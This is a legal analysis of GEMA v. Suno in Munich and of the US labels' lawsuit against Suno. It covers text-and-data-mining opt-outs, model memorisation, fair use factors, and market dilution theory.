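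- YouTube's terms of use prohibited scraping, the automated collection of content.
- The rolling cipher itself amounted to a machine-readable refusal.

Suno disputed every part of this. It said that it had taken the six songs only from YouTube, between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, and filed screenshots to show that the videos carried no reservation. It also said that the robots.txt file had contained no command against file downloads until at least June 2025. It argued that GEMA's own notice was not machine-readable and was not where a program collecting songs from YouTube would find it, and that YouTube, which has only a non-exclusive licence, could not opt out on the songwriters' behalf.

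The parties also disagreed about who had to prove what. GEMA wanted Suno to show where it had obtained each work, including any physical copies, who had published it there, and whether that source carried an opt-out. Suno replied that GEMA had to prove that a machine-readable opt-out existed for each song when it was downloaded.

PPC Land reports the three YouTube opt-outs and Suno's burden of proof as findings of the court. In the judgment they are only GEMA's arguments, and the judges rejected the exception without ruling on them. The burden of proof mattered less here because Suno had named YouTube as its source. It could decide a case against a developer that refuses to say where its data came from, because a rights holder cannot check for an opt-out without knowing which website the developer used.

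The cipher is the least natural of the three. It prevents downloads but contains no statement about data mining, and it would block a person saving one song for private use as well as an AI company. A prohibition in the terms of use states what the owner objects to, but it raises the question of whether ordinary prose is machine-readable, which German courts had already faced in Hamburg.

### Kneschke v. LAION and what remains lawful

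The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets used to train image generators. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website to check whether it matched its description, and then included a link to the picture in a dataset. The Hamburg Regional Court rejected his claim in September 2024, and a higher court upheld the result in December 2025, according to *GEMA v Suno* (2026), an article on the Munich judgment by the law firm Bristows.

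The Munich judges cited the Hamburg appeal ruling and agreed with it that section 44b applies to AI training. The two courts reached different results because they dealt with different copies. LAION copied the photograph to analyse it, and Kneschke did not sue over a model that could reproduce it. LAION also didn't have to bypass a technical lock, since the agency displayed the picture openly.

Bristows describes the Hamburg approach to machine-readable opt-outs as friendly to rights holders. That fits the first judgment, in which the court suggested that a prohibition in ordinary language could be enough if software can interpret it. The appeal court applied a stricter test, based on what software could do in 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture. Suno downloaded its files two to three years later, when chatbots could already read a website's terms of use. The scraping ban in YouTube's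 terms might therefore pass even that test, if YouTube was entitled to opt out.

The Hamburg and Munich rulings leave considerable room for unlicensed training. Suppose a developer in Germany trains a music generator on songs that anyone may download and whose owners have not opted out, and the model cannot reproduce any of them. On the Munich court's reasoning, section 44b permits the training files, and the model contains no copies that need an exception. If the developer had ripped the songs from YouTube, the model would still contain no copies, but the training files would infringe.

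The harder case is a developer that lawfully obtains a million songs and then discovers that its model can reproduce twenty of them. It would need a licence for those twenty, since they are stored in the model, but it is unclear whether it would also lose the exception for the training files. The judges wrote that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works. Taken literally, this could make all million downloads unlawful. Elsewhere in their reasoning, however, the judges approved of copying to prepare training data, without making this depend on how the model turns out. They did not need to resolve the question, since Suno's preparatory copies were not part of the German claim.

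Suno argued that such a rule would unconstitutionally restrict a business model that EU and German law accept. The judges replied that neither legal system recognises a business model based on taking other people's property for profit. They noted that proposals for a broader exception always include payment for authors, and that Suno could buy a licence.

A rights holder would still have to prove memorisation one work at a time. Freshfields points out that the court needed 137 pages for six songs, and that better output filters could make the evidence harder to obtain. A developer could therefore have thousands of songs in its model and face claims over only a few of them.

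### The refused referral and Like Company v. Google

Section 44b implements an EU directive, so the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the exception means. A first-instance court may refer questions to it but does not have to, and the Munich judges refused Suno's request for a referral. They relied on existing case law about copying, and saw no reason to ask how to interpret the data-mining exception because, in their view, the facts fell outside it.

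The judges' reasoning about the exception is circular, because whether a song stored in a model falls outside Article 4 is itself a question about what Article 4 means. They may have answered it correctly, but they had no Court of Justice decision on generative AI to follow. Freshfields accepts that they had no duty to refer the case but thinks they may have missed a chance to create legal certainty.

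The Court of Justice was already considering the question in *Like Company v. Google* (C-250/25). Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, sued Google over the use of its articles by the chatbot Gemini (formerly Bard). On 3 April 2025, a Hungarian court referred four questions, which the law firm Stephenson Harwood describes as the first on generative AI and copyright. Two concern the chatbot's answers, and the other two concern whether training a language model involves reproduction and, if so, whether Article 4 permits it.

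The court's Grand Chamber, which hears especially important cases, held the hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*. That was one day after the hearing in Munich. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the judges a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, he found that a chatbot may infringe press publishers' rights by reusing their publications in real time. The judges are still deliberating.

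Szpunar's finding about real-time reuse has little bearing on Suno, whose model did not look up the six songs on the internet when a user entered a prompt. The answers on training could affect Suno much more, because German courts would have to follow them on appeal:

- If Article 4 covers training files but not works retained in the model, the Munich court's first ground stands.
- If Article 4 also covers retained works, that ground fails, and Suno's alleged lack of lawful access becomes decisive.
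- If Article 4 does not cover generative AI at all, developers lose even the protection that the Munich judges were willing to give them.

The judgment may not settle all of this. In the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026), Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues urged the court to be cautious and called the facts of the reference unclear. If Gemini fetched Like Company's articles from the web, the court could decide the case without ruling on whether a model's parameters can contain a copy. GEMA's dispute with Suno would raise that question more directly, and a higher German court can still refer it.

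Politicians also disagree about how far the exception should extend. CEPA, a think tank, reports that Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, insists that it covers AI training, while the European Parliament is considering compulsory licensing. The Munich judgment is compatible with Virkkunen's position on training data, and conflicts with it only if she means that the exception also covers songs that stay in the model.

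### Fixed conditions and open weighing

Verfassungsblog (2025) contrasts the EU's specific rules on data mining with the general fair use defence in the United States. Under section 44b, a developer that lacks lawful access loses the exception, no matter how useful its product is or how little harm it causes. An American judge can treat the lack of lawful access as one factor among several and still find the use fair.

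The European rule also lets songwriters veto training by validly opting out, without having to show that it would harm the market for their songs. An American songwriter cannot defeat fair use with a notice on a website, and may end up in a long dispute over market harm. But a European owner who fails to opt out receives nothing for training that meets the other conditions, even if it causes harm.

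Fixed conditions should make it easier for a developer to know in advance whether it may copy a work, since it can check before downloading a song whether access is lawful and whether the owner has opted out. The Munich ruling reduces that advantage, because a developer can only find out whether its model has memorised the song after training it. The outputs therefore matter under German law too, although the exception does not mention them.

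## GEMA v. Suno: how the Munich court applied American fair use law

Suno made its training copies of the six songs in the United States, where German copyright law does not apply. The Munich court applied American law to those copies and decided all four fair use factors against Suno, before any American judge had ruled on fair use in the labels' cases. The court relied heavily on the recordings in which Suno's generator had reproduced the songs.

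### Why a Munich court could rule on copying in America

GEMA added the American claim on 21 October 2025, nine months after it first sued. Suno objected that a German court had no jurisdiction over acts that took place entirely in the United States.

The court based its jurisdiction on section 131 of the German Collecting Societies Act. Under the first paragraph, a collecting society must sue where the infringement took place or where the infringer is based. The second paragraph lets the society combine its claims against one infringer if they would otherwise go to different courts. For example, GEMA could combine its claims against a promoter who staged unlicensed concerts in Hamburg and Cologne.

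LG München I extended the rule to infringements in Germany and the United States. Where no treaty applies, German courts use the rules that allocate cases among courts inside Germany to determine their international jurisdiction. Suno did not contest jurisdiction over its acts in Germany, so GEMA could bring the American claim alongside the German ones.

Suno argued that the second paragraph only lets a society choose among courts that already have jurisdiction. The history of the rule gives this argument some support. Courts in Berlin used to let the collecting society sue promoters at its own seat, and lawmakers in the 1960s wanted to end that disadvantage for promoters. They added the second paragraph so the society would not have to pursue a travelling promoter from town to town. The judges replied that lawmakers had deliberately used general wording, and that it does not require every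 infringement to have happened in Germany.

An appeal court may not accept that reply, because the second paragraph applies when the first gives jurisdiction to different courts, and a German statute cannot give jurisdiction to a court in Massachusetts. But the judges also reasoned that if the law required a closer connection to Germany, the case had one, because GEMA is based there, most of the songwriters are German, and the American and German infringements are closely related.

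Bristows points out that only collecting societies can use this rule, so a label or publisher would need another basis for suing in Germany over American training. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a report by a British journalists' union branch, notes that Getty's case against Stability AI in London had partly failed because the training took place abroad. GEMA's general counsel, Kai Welp, welcomed being able to sue in Munich wherever a company trains its model. He said European lawmakers would still have to stop developers from moving to countries with weak copyright laws, according to Interspace Music's *German Court Rules Suno AI Infringed Copyright in GEMA Lawsuit*.

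### How the judges found and applied American law

The applicable law was a separate question from jurisdiction. Article 8 of the EU's Rome II Regulation requires courts to judge an infringement of intellectual property under the law of the country for which the owner claims protection, even if that country is outside the EU. GEMA claimed protection for the United States, so American law determined whether the songs had copyright there, whether Suno had infringed it and whether fair use excused the copying.

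German law still governed two matters. It determined whether the songwriters had validly transferred their rights to GEMA, because that was a question about German contracts. The judges also assessed the evidence under German procedural rules. They had already found under those rules that Suno's model had memorised the songs, and they used that finding in the fair use analysis.

Section 293 of the German Code of Civil Procedure requires a court to determine the content of foreign law, including how foreign courts apply it. The court may appoint an expert or do its own research. The judges refused Suno's request for an expert and instead used the US copyright statute, the American decisions the parties had filed, and the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich.

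The court had little difficulty establishing infringement. All six songs met American law's very low standard for originality. Suno had downloaded them, converted them into other formats and stored backups, and each of these acts made a copy. The judges did not decide whether the model itself is a copy under American law, because GEMA's American claim concerned only the training. A higher court could therefore reject the German finding that the model contains the songs without overturning the American part of the judgment. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on the songs or that its generator had produced the recordings, and the court could base its fair use analysis on those two facts.

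### The American decisions before the court

The judges took their general approach from the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and Andy Warhol based a series of portraits on the photograph. In 2016 Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to a magazine. The Supreme Court held that the first factor, the purpose and character of the use, favoured Goldsmith because both pictures served as portraits of Prince for magazines and the foundation's use was commercial.

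Before *Warhol*, a defendant could often win the first factor by showing that the new work had a new meaning or character. Under *Warhol*, that difference is a matter of degree, which a court must balance against the commercial nature of the use. A commercial user whose purpose is much the same as the original's will probably lose the factor unless it has another justification for copying.

Suno relied on two June 2025 decisions from the federal court for the Northern District of California, which it described to the Munich judges as the only American rulings on training generative models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, book authors sued the developer of the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on their books was highly transformative and was fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought and keep the scans in an internal library. But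 he held that the pirated books Anthropic had downloaded for the same library were not covered by fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books for users.

Anthropic later settled the claims over the pirated copies, and the court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. It covers about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each, according to SKW Schwarz.

Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after *Bartz*. Meta had trained its Llama models on books, including copies from a shadow library, a website that distributes pirated books. Even with prompts designed to extract training data, Llama produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. Chhabria also called the training highly transformative, and he reluctantly ruled for Meta. He thought unlicensed training would often be unlawful because AI output could flood the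 market for human work, a theory known as market dilution. The plaintiffs lost because they had given him no evidence of such harm.

An earlier American decision had gone against the developer, although it did not concern generative AI. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross had trained a legal search engine on material derived from the summaries of court decisions in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defense in February 2025, finding that its use was commercial, was not transformative, and helped it build a competitor to Westlaw. Ross's search results did not show users the summaries, so a developer can lose on fair use even if its product never reproduces the training material. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in June 2025 to review the decision.

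The Munich judges distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rather than rejecting them. They reasoned that the training material in those cases was "not, or not substantially, made accessible to users in the outputs", as translated in The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*. GEMA, by contrast, had shown six recognisable songs in Suno's outputs.

### The four factors

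The judges accepted that training a music generator can generally be transformative, because it uses new technology to create new music. But *Warhol* requires a court to examine the specific use, and the judges included the six recordings in that use. People listen to those recordings for the same reason they listen to the original songs, and Suno had added nothing significantly new. Suno argued that its purpose was to learn about musical style and structure and to build software. LG München I held that the objective purpose of the use matters, not Suno's intentions.

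Suno also cited American decisions that allowed search engines to show thumbnails of copyrighted pictures. The judges answered that a thumbnail directs people to the website with the original, whereas a Suno recording of "Daddy Cool" is itself something to listen to. They treated the use as commercial because Suno sells subscriptions and had avoided paying for the songs.

The second factor, the nature of the work, favoured GEMA because songs are highly creative. Suno pointed out that all six songs were already published, but the judges thought this made little difference. This factor probably matters least of the four, since Meta won its case even though Judge Chhabria decided the factor against it.

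The third factor is the amount copied, and Suno had copied complete songs. American courts sometimes allow copying a whole work if the copies stay inside a technical process and the copier needs them to reach something that copyright does not protect. In *Sega v. Accolade*, for example, a game developer copied Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games. The Munich judges thought Suno could not rely on such cases because its users had received recognisable versions of the songs.

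They added that Suno had not explained why it needed these six songs in particular, and they made the same objection under the first factor. No developer could meet that demand, even one that needed a large collection, because a model trained on millions of recordings does not depend on any single one. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria more sensibly accepted that Meta had reason to copy whole books because high-quality text improves a language model. Suno had similarly explained that excerpts don't show how a song develops over several minutes.

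The fourth factor is the effect on the market. GEMA defined the market as music that people play and listen to, with income from streaming, downloads, radio and television. The judges found that Suno's recordings could replace the songs in that market, since even a user with a free account can generate, save and publish them. Suno argued that nobody had shown that people listened to its versions instead of the originals, and that the generator's public benefit outweighed any harm. The judges held that Suno bore the burden of proof, because fair use is a defence, and had not met it.

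### Bypassing the cipher as bad faith

Under the first factor, the judges also considered how Suno had obtained the songs. They followed American decisions that treat YouTube's rolling cipher as an access control, and concluded that Suno had broken the American ban on bypassing such controls. In their view, Suno had acted in bad faith, which weighed heavily against fair use but did not automatically rule it out.

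Their main authority was *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). *The Nation* magazine had published excerpts from former president Gerald Ford's memoirs before the book came out, using a manuscript it knew someone had taken without permission. The Supreme Court counted this against the magazine and wrote that fair use presupposes good faith.

The Munich judges acknowledged that some lower courts and scholars disagree. They cited an article by Judge Pierre Leval, who argued that authors do not lose copyright protection for lying or stealing to get their information. But the Supreme Court has moved towards Leval's view since 1985. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), it quoted his article and said it was justified to be sceptical about whether bad faith has any role in fair use. The Munich judges cited *Google v. Oracle* on other points but did not mention this passage in their discussion of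 bad faith. Their claim that the Supreme Court clearly counts unlawful acquisition against a defendant is therefore much too confident.

The Munich judges also overstated *Bartz* when they wrote that the use of pirated copies had prevented Alsup from treating training on them as transformative. But his ruling against Anthropic concerned the permanent library. He also said that piracy would infringe even if the developer used the copies only for training and then deleted them, but the Munich judges themselves had noted earlier that he did not need to decide this. Chhabria did not think that piracy ruled out fair use, and doubted that bad faith mattered much.

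The finding of bad faith also has a gap, because the judges did not decide whether Suno had made an honest mistake about the law. Suno said it had honestly believed the cipher was a copy control, which American law allows people to bypass. The judges could still count a breach of the ban against Suno, but it is hard to call Suno's conduct bad faith without deciding whether it believed it was acting lawfully.

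The court would probably have reached the same result without considering bad faith. The judges said the first factor already weighed against Suno because its use was commercial and lacked a justification.

### How many copies would users make?

According to PPC Land, the court supported its finding of market harm with a calculation based on Suno's 2.21 million visitors in October 2024. GEMA had entered four prompts for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". The judges thought the effect on the market would be significant even if only one prompt in four, or one in 176, produced a close copy.

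If every visitor entered one prompt and one prompt in 176 produced a copy, users would have made about 12,600 copies that month. If one prompt in four did, they would have made 552,500. Both figures assume that every visitor did what GEMA did and entered the original lyrics and title of a song that the model had memorised. A prompt without them, such as a request for a birthday song about a dog, is very unlikely to produce a copy of "Atemlos".

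Assuming one prompt per visitor, the number of copies is the number of visitors multiplied by the share who enter such lyrics and by the chance that one of these prompts produces a copy. The table shows how the result changes with that share.

| Visitors who enter the lyrics and title of a memorised song | Copies per month at 1 in 4 | Copies per month at 1 in 176 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 552,500 | 12,557 |
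| 1 in 100 | 5,525 | 126 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 553 | 13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 55 | 1 |

Nobody gave the court a figure for this share. LG München I cited YouTube tutorials that showed people how to make covers of their favourite songs with Suno. In February 2025, a Reddit user was surprised that Suno had started to show an error message when they entered a song's original lyrics. This suggests that users entered real lyrics and that Suno had begun to block them within weeks of GEMA's lawsuit, but it doesn't show how common the practice was.

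The chance that Suno produces a copy is also uncertain. GEMA did not file all its results, so the true rate for "Atemlos" could be higher than one in 176. Active users probably enter many prompts a month, which would increase the number of copies, but a user may delete a copy after hearing it once.

The court had better arguments for market harm than this calculation. American judges ask what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, so the harm need not already be large. Suno also had the burden of proof and could find out much more easily than GEMA what its users typed. If hardly anyone pasted in real lyrics, Suno could have used its records to show that.

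GEMA also benefited from suing over compositions. A fan who generates a new version of "Forever Young" with Suno may still listen to Alphaville's recording just as often, so the label might lose nothing. But songwriters also earn royalties from cover versions, so the Suno version can still cost them a royalty.

### Can an output make the training unfair?

Most importantly, the court judged the training copies by what the model later produced. GEMA's American claim concerned only the copies Suno had made for training. The six recordings, which GEMA's staff and lawyers had generated in Germany, served as evidence. Suno argued that such rare outputs could not change the purpose of the training. The judges replied that the outputs were serious infringements and central to the dispute.

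The Munich judges relied on a remark in *Bartz*. Judge Alsup had written that if users had received infringing outputs, "Authors would have a different case". The Munich judges took this to mean that he would have judged the training differently. But he wrote in the next sentence that the authors could bring such a case if the outputs ever became infringing. He may have meant a separate lawsuit over the outputs, in which case the training would still be fair use.

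*Warhol* can also support Suno on this point. The Supreme Court ruled only on the licence to the magazine and expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had been allowed to create the portraits. A judge who separated uses as strictly could hold that copying "Rasputin" to train a model was fair use but that giving a user a new version of the song was not.

*Kadrey* gives the Munich court firmer support. Chhabria listed three ways training could harm the market for a work, and one was that the model might reproduce the work or something very similar. He said that Llama would threaten the market for the authors' books if it could generate significant parts of them. In the *Google Books* case of 2015, another federal appeals court considered what users could see when it decided whether Google could scan whole books. Google showed only short snippets and blocked parts of every book, so nobody could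 assemble a substitute. Under this approach, whether a hidden copy is fair depends partly on what the copier lets the public do with it.

The Munich court's approach is probably right in principle, since a company does not copy a song for training as an end in itself. It is harder to say how many close copies a generator must produce before its training becomes unfair. Suno copied millions of recordings in the same way, and GEMA proved that the generator produced close copies of six songs. An American judge would probably want to know whether those six were rare failures or whether the generator regularly produces close copies. In *Kadrey*, it mattered that Llama could not produce any significant percentage of the authors' books.

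The Munich judges did not need to answer that question, because GEMA had asked them to rule on only six songs. According to PPC Land, they wrote that denying Suno the defence in this one case would not hold back progress or competition. Under their reasoning, the same training process can be unlawful for "Big in Japan" and lawful for a song that the model never reproduces. This limits the ruling, but as under the German exception, developers cannot know before training which copies will turn out to be unlawful.

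### What an American judge might take from the ruling

The Munich ruling does not bind any American court. A judge in Massachusetts may consider it as one more opinion on American law, but does not have to find it persuasive. American trial judges do not even have to follow each other. Chhabria, for example, openly disagreed with parts of *Bartz* two days after Alsup published it. American law sometimes prevents a company from disputing an issue it lost in an earlier case, but the Munich judgment is not final, and it concerns six compositions that the labels are not suing over.

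Suno said that the ruling misrepresents both its technology and US law, Interspace Music reports. GEMA presents the judgment as confirmation that Suno broke the law in both Germany and the United States and must pay for a licence. SKW Schwarz concludes more narrowly that fair use depends on how closely the actual outputs resemble the protected works, even if the training method is transformative in the abstract.

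Musicologize's *The GEMA v Suno verdict dropped today*, a blog post about the music side of the case, calls the fair use reasoning logical but says it relies on the premise of memorisation. That is a fair criticism of the judges' written reasons, but they could have reached the same result from the recordings alone, without deciding how the model had produced them.

The labels can cite the ruling against Suno, but what mattered most in Munich was that the judges found recognisable melodies, harmonies and rhythms in the outputs. The labels' case concerns rights in sound recordings, which in American law do not cover imitations made of new sounds. Suno could therefore argue that the six recordings from Munich would not have infringed any label's rights in the United States, and that the court's reason for distinguishing *Bartz* and *Kadrey* does not apply to the labels.

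## Universal and Sony v. Suno in Massachusetts

On 24 June 2024 the labels sued Suno in the federal court in Massachusetts, where the company has its headquarters. They accused it only of copying their recordings to train its models, evidently because American copyright in sound recordings does not cover imitations.

Suno has since admitted that it trained on tens of millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube. The main dispute is now whether the copying was fair use, and in particular whether AI music that doesn't infringe any recording can still count as harm to the labels. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV is unlikely to decide this before autumn 2027.

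### Suing over the training copies

In UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024), the Universal, Sony and Warner companies relied only on the right to reproduce their recordings. They split this into two claims because ordinary federal copyright does not cover recordings made before 15 February 1972, which the Music Modernization Act protects separately with much the same remedies. The labels called their list of 560 recordings a sample and said they would extend it later.

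The labels also wrote that they were "not presently alleging" that Suno's outputs infringed their recordings. They reserved the right to do so if discovery showed that the outputs "directly or indirectly recapture" parts of those recordings, the copyright statute's wording for copying a sound recording. Universal and Sony repeated the reservation two years later in UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), after Warner had settled. Their experts had examined Suno's training data by then, so the labels have probably not found their own audio in the outputs, although they may also have wanted to keep the case simple.

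Suno had refused to tell the labels what it trained on, calling its training data "confidential business information", so in 2024 they still needed its outputs as evidence. They tested the generator much as GEMA later did, by entering a song's original lyrics with a description of its style.

| Recording | Artist named in the prompt? | Similar outputs | Example of a similarity the labels reported |
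|---|---|---|---|
| Chuck Berry, "Johnny B. Goode" | No | 29 | Rhythm of the chorus and shape of the melody on "go Johnny, go, go" |
| Bill Haley & His Comets, "Rock Around the Clock" | Yes | 10 | Four opening lines with many identical notes |
| Jerry Lee Lewis, "Great Balls of Fire" | Yes | 10 | Large upward leap to the word "great" |
| B.B. King, "The Thrill Is Gone" | No | 6 | Same pitches on the title phrase |
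| Michael Bublé, "Sway" | Yes | 12 | Identical opening phrase |

The labels concluded that these similarities would be impossible unless Suno had copied their recordings. Suno (2024) pointed out in its answer that Spotify has hundreds of recordings of "Johnny B. Goode". A model could have learned the melody from any of them, and two music publishers that are not part of the lawsuit own the song itself. Suno was right about this. The tests show that the model had learned the songs, which GEMA needed to prove, but a label has to prove that Suno copied its particular recording.

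Two other kinds of output are more direct evidence that Suno copied recordings. Given the prompt "70s pop", Suno produced a track called "Prancing Queen". The labels say even a devoted ABBA fan would struggle to tell its vocals from the band's. Another track began with the spoken tag that the producer CashMoneyAP puts on his recordings, although the prompt did not mention him. Cover versions by other artists would be unlikely to contain such vocals or the tag. But the tag appears on many tracks, so it doesn't show which one Suno copied.

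### What Suno has admitted

Suno made most of these tests unnecessary within six weeks by describing its training data in its answer of 1 August 2024. It said it had trained its model on tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably included" some that the labels owned. According to Suno, the data comprised essentially all music files of reasonable quality on the open internet, collected while "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like".

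Suno did not mention YouTube in that answer. According to the labels, it disclosed during discovery that it had used the download tools YT-DL and YT-DLP. Suno (2026) then admitted in its answer of 1 September 2026 that it used YT-DLP to obtain YouTube audio for training. It denies that this was unlawful. The labels' claim that Suno illegally bypassed YouTube's protection is separate from the question of fair use.

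The admissions are broad, but Suno has not admitted copying any particular recording on the labels' list. It says it doesn't know whether the labels own those recordings, and it disputes some of their copyright registrations. It also pleads that any infringement was innocent, which could reduce damages to $200 per work. These points could affect the size of an award, but they are unlikely to spare Suno liability if it loses on fair use.

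The labels also became more confident about how much Suno had copied. In 2024 they alleged, based on Suno's outputs, that it had copied "at least" the most important parts of their recordings. In 2026 they alleged that it had copied the entire recordings, which matches Suno's explanation in Munich that it needed complete tracks.

### Suno's case for fair use

Suno describes the training copies as part of a "back-end technological process" that the public never sees or hears. It made them to analyse what different kinds of music have in common, such as how drumbeats differ between country and hip-hop, and used the results to build a tool for making new songs. Suno argues that the labels' case fails because they chose not to challenge the outputs. It claimed in 2024 that no American court had rejected fair use for internal copies that led to a non-infringing product.

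Suno relies on decisions that allowed Google to scan library books for a search index, an image search engine to copy pictures for thumbnails, and a plagiarism checker to copy student papers. These products did not compete with the works their makers had copied. *Sega v. Accolade* and *Google v. Oracle* are more useful to Suno because in both cases the copier's product competed with the owner's. But both concerned computer code, which has functional parts that copyright protects weakly or not at all, whereas Suno copied music for the way it sounds.

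Suno's claim about an unbroken line of decisions is also out of date. Six months after Suno filed its answer, the judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* rejected fair use for a search engine whose results did not reproduce the training material. The appeal could still restore Suno's argument.

Suno compares its model to a musician who has studied many records, and argues that nobody owns a genre or style. The labels could answer that a musician can learn a style by listening, without making and keeping copies of millions of recordings. The freedom to imitate a style therefore protects Suno's output more clearly than it protects how Suno built its model.

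Suno also denies that its outputs contain samples of existing recordings. It says the model stores information about musical styles and generates new sounds. Suno relies on section 114(b), which allows imitations of a sound recording, and on that rule's history. Record companies spent the 1950s and 1960s lobbying for federal copyright in recordings, but the industry also worried that a new record could infringe merely by sounding like an older one. Congress granted the copyright in 1971 but excluded imitations from it. Suno presents the labels' lawsuit as an attempt to escape that compromise.

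This is a strong argument about outputs, but section 114(b) does not excuse the training copies. Suno still needs a fair use defense for those copies, even if every output is lawful.

Whether Suno's product is "non-infringing," as the company describes it, also depends on whose rights are at issue. In its first answer, Suno said the labels' lawyers had apparently infringed the publishers' rights in "Johnny B. Goode" by entering the lyrics. A track that also reproduces the melody may infringe those rights too. The Munich judges counted such outputs against Suno, but the claimant there was the songwriters' society. It is unclear how much weight Saylor would give to the rights of publishers who are not suing in his court.

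Suno says its safeguards prevent outputs that are too close to a particular recording. It told the court in 2024 that it had designed the tool to reject prompts naming an artist, and that it scanned uploaded audio for commercial recordings. But the labels' successful prompts included "jerry lee lewis", "bill haley comets" and "disco abba pop". Either Suno had not yet introduced the name filter when the labels ran their tests, or the filter missed these names.

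### The copyright misuse defence

Suno's second defence, copyright misuse, does not depend on fair use. Suno accuses the labels of using their copyrights to gain power that copyright law does not confer. A defendant can prove misuse by showing a breach of competition law, another unlawful extension of the owner's monopoly, or a violation of the policies behind copyright. If the defence succeeds, the owner cannot enforce the copyright while the misuse continues. The defendant does not have to be a victim of the misuse.

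Suno estimated in 2024 that Universal, Sony and Warner controlled well over 75 per cent of the recordings Americans usually listen to. It cited an appeals court decision that the major labels had used their market power to extract excessive royalties from licensees. It also alleged that the labels put "no AI" terms into their licences and may have used their trade association, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), to jointly refuse to deal with AI music start-ups.

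The decision on royalties did not concern AI, so Suno still has to prove its most important allegations in this case. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to make Apple sit for a deposition* (2026), Suno is seeking evidence from Apple about its licensing talks with Universal and Sony, whether Apple has considered running Apple Music without either label's catalogue, and what the labels told Apple about Suno. Apple asked a California court to block the questioning, and the judge scheduled a hearing for 1 December 2026.

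The licensing deals since late 2025 make a continuing boycott harder to prove, because Warner now licenses Suno and both Warner and Universal license Udio. The deals don't disprove an earlier agreement among the labels, but a defence that lasts only as long as the misuse would help Suno much less if the labels have already stopped.

### Competition and lost licences

The labels argue that all four fair use factors favour them. On the first factor, they say that Suno's outputs serve the same purpose as the recordings it copied, to entertain and move people. Suno sells subscriptions, with more expensive plans allowing more songs, and lets paying users put the results on streaming services. The labels say Suno had no reason to train its models on the recordings except to produce competing music.

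This is the labels' best answer to *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, where both judges considered training a language model highly transformative. A chatbot trained on novels can also write software or summarise a contract, whereas Suno's generator mainly makes music, which is what the labels sell. Suno can reply that it lets people who cannot play an instrument make songs, which a recording does not do. However, the user still ends up with a track to listen to, which the Munich judges considered decisive.

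On the fourth fair use factor, the labels claim two kinds of lost licensing income. A company that wants music could generate a sound-alike almost for free instead of licensing the original, and AI developers that can train without permission have less reason to pay for a training licence.

The claim about training licences may be circular, because if training is fair use, developers don't need a licence and the labels have lost nothing they were entitled to. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected lost training fees as harm for similar reasons. American courts have sometimes avoided the circularity by counting lost fees only where a licensing market already exists or is likely to develop. The labels can show such a market, since Suno itself has a licence from Warner. That is better evidence than the authors had in the California cases, but to count these fees, Saylor would still have to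 disagree with both judges.

### Market dilution

The labels' broader theory of harm is market dilution. They argue that Suno's users can make so many tracks, so quickly, that AI music will take listeners and royalties away from human recordings as a whole. This theory does not require anyone to choose a Suno track over a particular recording by Chuck Berry.

On a streaming service, dilution can occur through the way royalties are shared. Services commonly put part of their revenue into a pool and divide it among rights holders according to their share of all streams. If AI tracks take 0.5 per cent of the streams and the pool stays the same size, payments to everyone else fall by 0.5 per cent on average, so a label that would have received $1 million gets about $995,000. If AI tracks take 20 per cent, the label gets about $800,000. This can happen even if no AI track resembles any of the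 label's recordings.

Chhabria gave the theory its strongest judicial support in *Kadrey*. He reasoned that the fourth factor concerns substitution, and that a flood of new works can substitute for existing ones without copying them. He thought this mattered especially for generative AI because one person can use it to produce huge numbers of competing works with little effort. He expected the effect to vary. He thought AI books would probably not hurt Agatha Christie's sales but might stop the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. Meta won anyway, so these remarks did not decide the case.

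Alsup had rejected the theory in *Bartz*, comparing the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing books. National Law Review's *Universal Music Group May Have Admitted "Dilution" Theory in Copyright Infringement Case* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this was "not the kind of competitive or creative displacement that concerns the Copyright Act". Chhabria found the comparison a poor one because of the difference in speed and scale.

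The U.S. Copyright Office also supported the theory in the May 2025 pre-publication version of its report on AI training. It acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory", but noted that the statute refers to *the effect* of a use on the market, not only to sales lost to copies. It saw a serious risk that AI would dilute markets for the kinds of works used in training, and gave diluted royalty pools as an example. The *National Law Review* article, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, presents the report as finding no support for dilution in statutes or case law, but leaves out the Office's conclusion. Courts may find the report persuasive but do not have to follow it.

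Edward Lee, a Santa Clara University law professor quoted in the article, objects that the dilution theory would treat every output as harming every work in the training data. Authors normally have no copyright claim against a rival whose book or song is not substantially similar to theirs. Lee also thinks the theory would violate the First Amendment by restricting new expression that copies nothing. His objection is particularly strong for sound recordings, because Congress expressly allowed imitations of them in section 114(b). However, that section only limits what a label can prohibit, and does not specify which market effects a judge should ignore when deciding whether Suno's own copying was fair.

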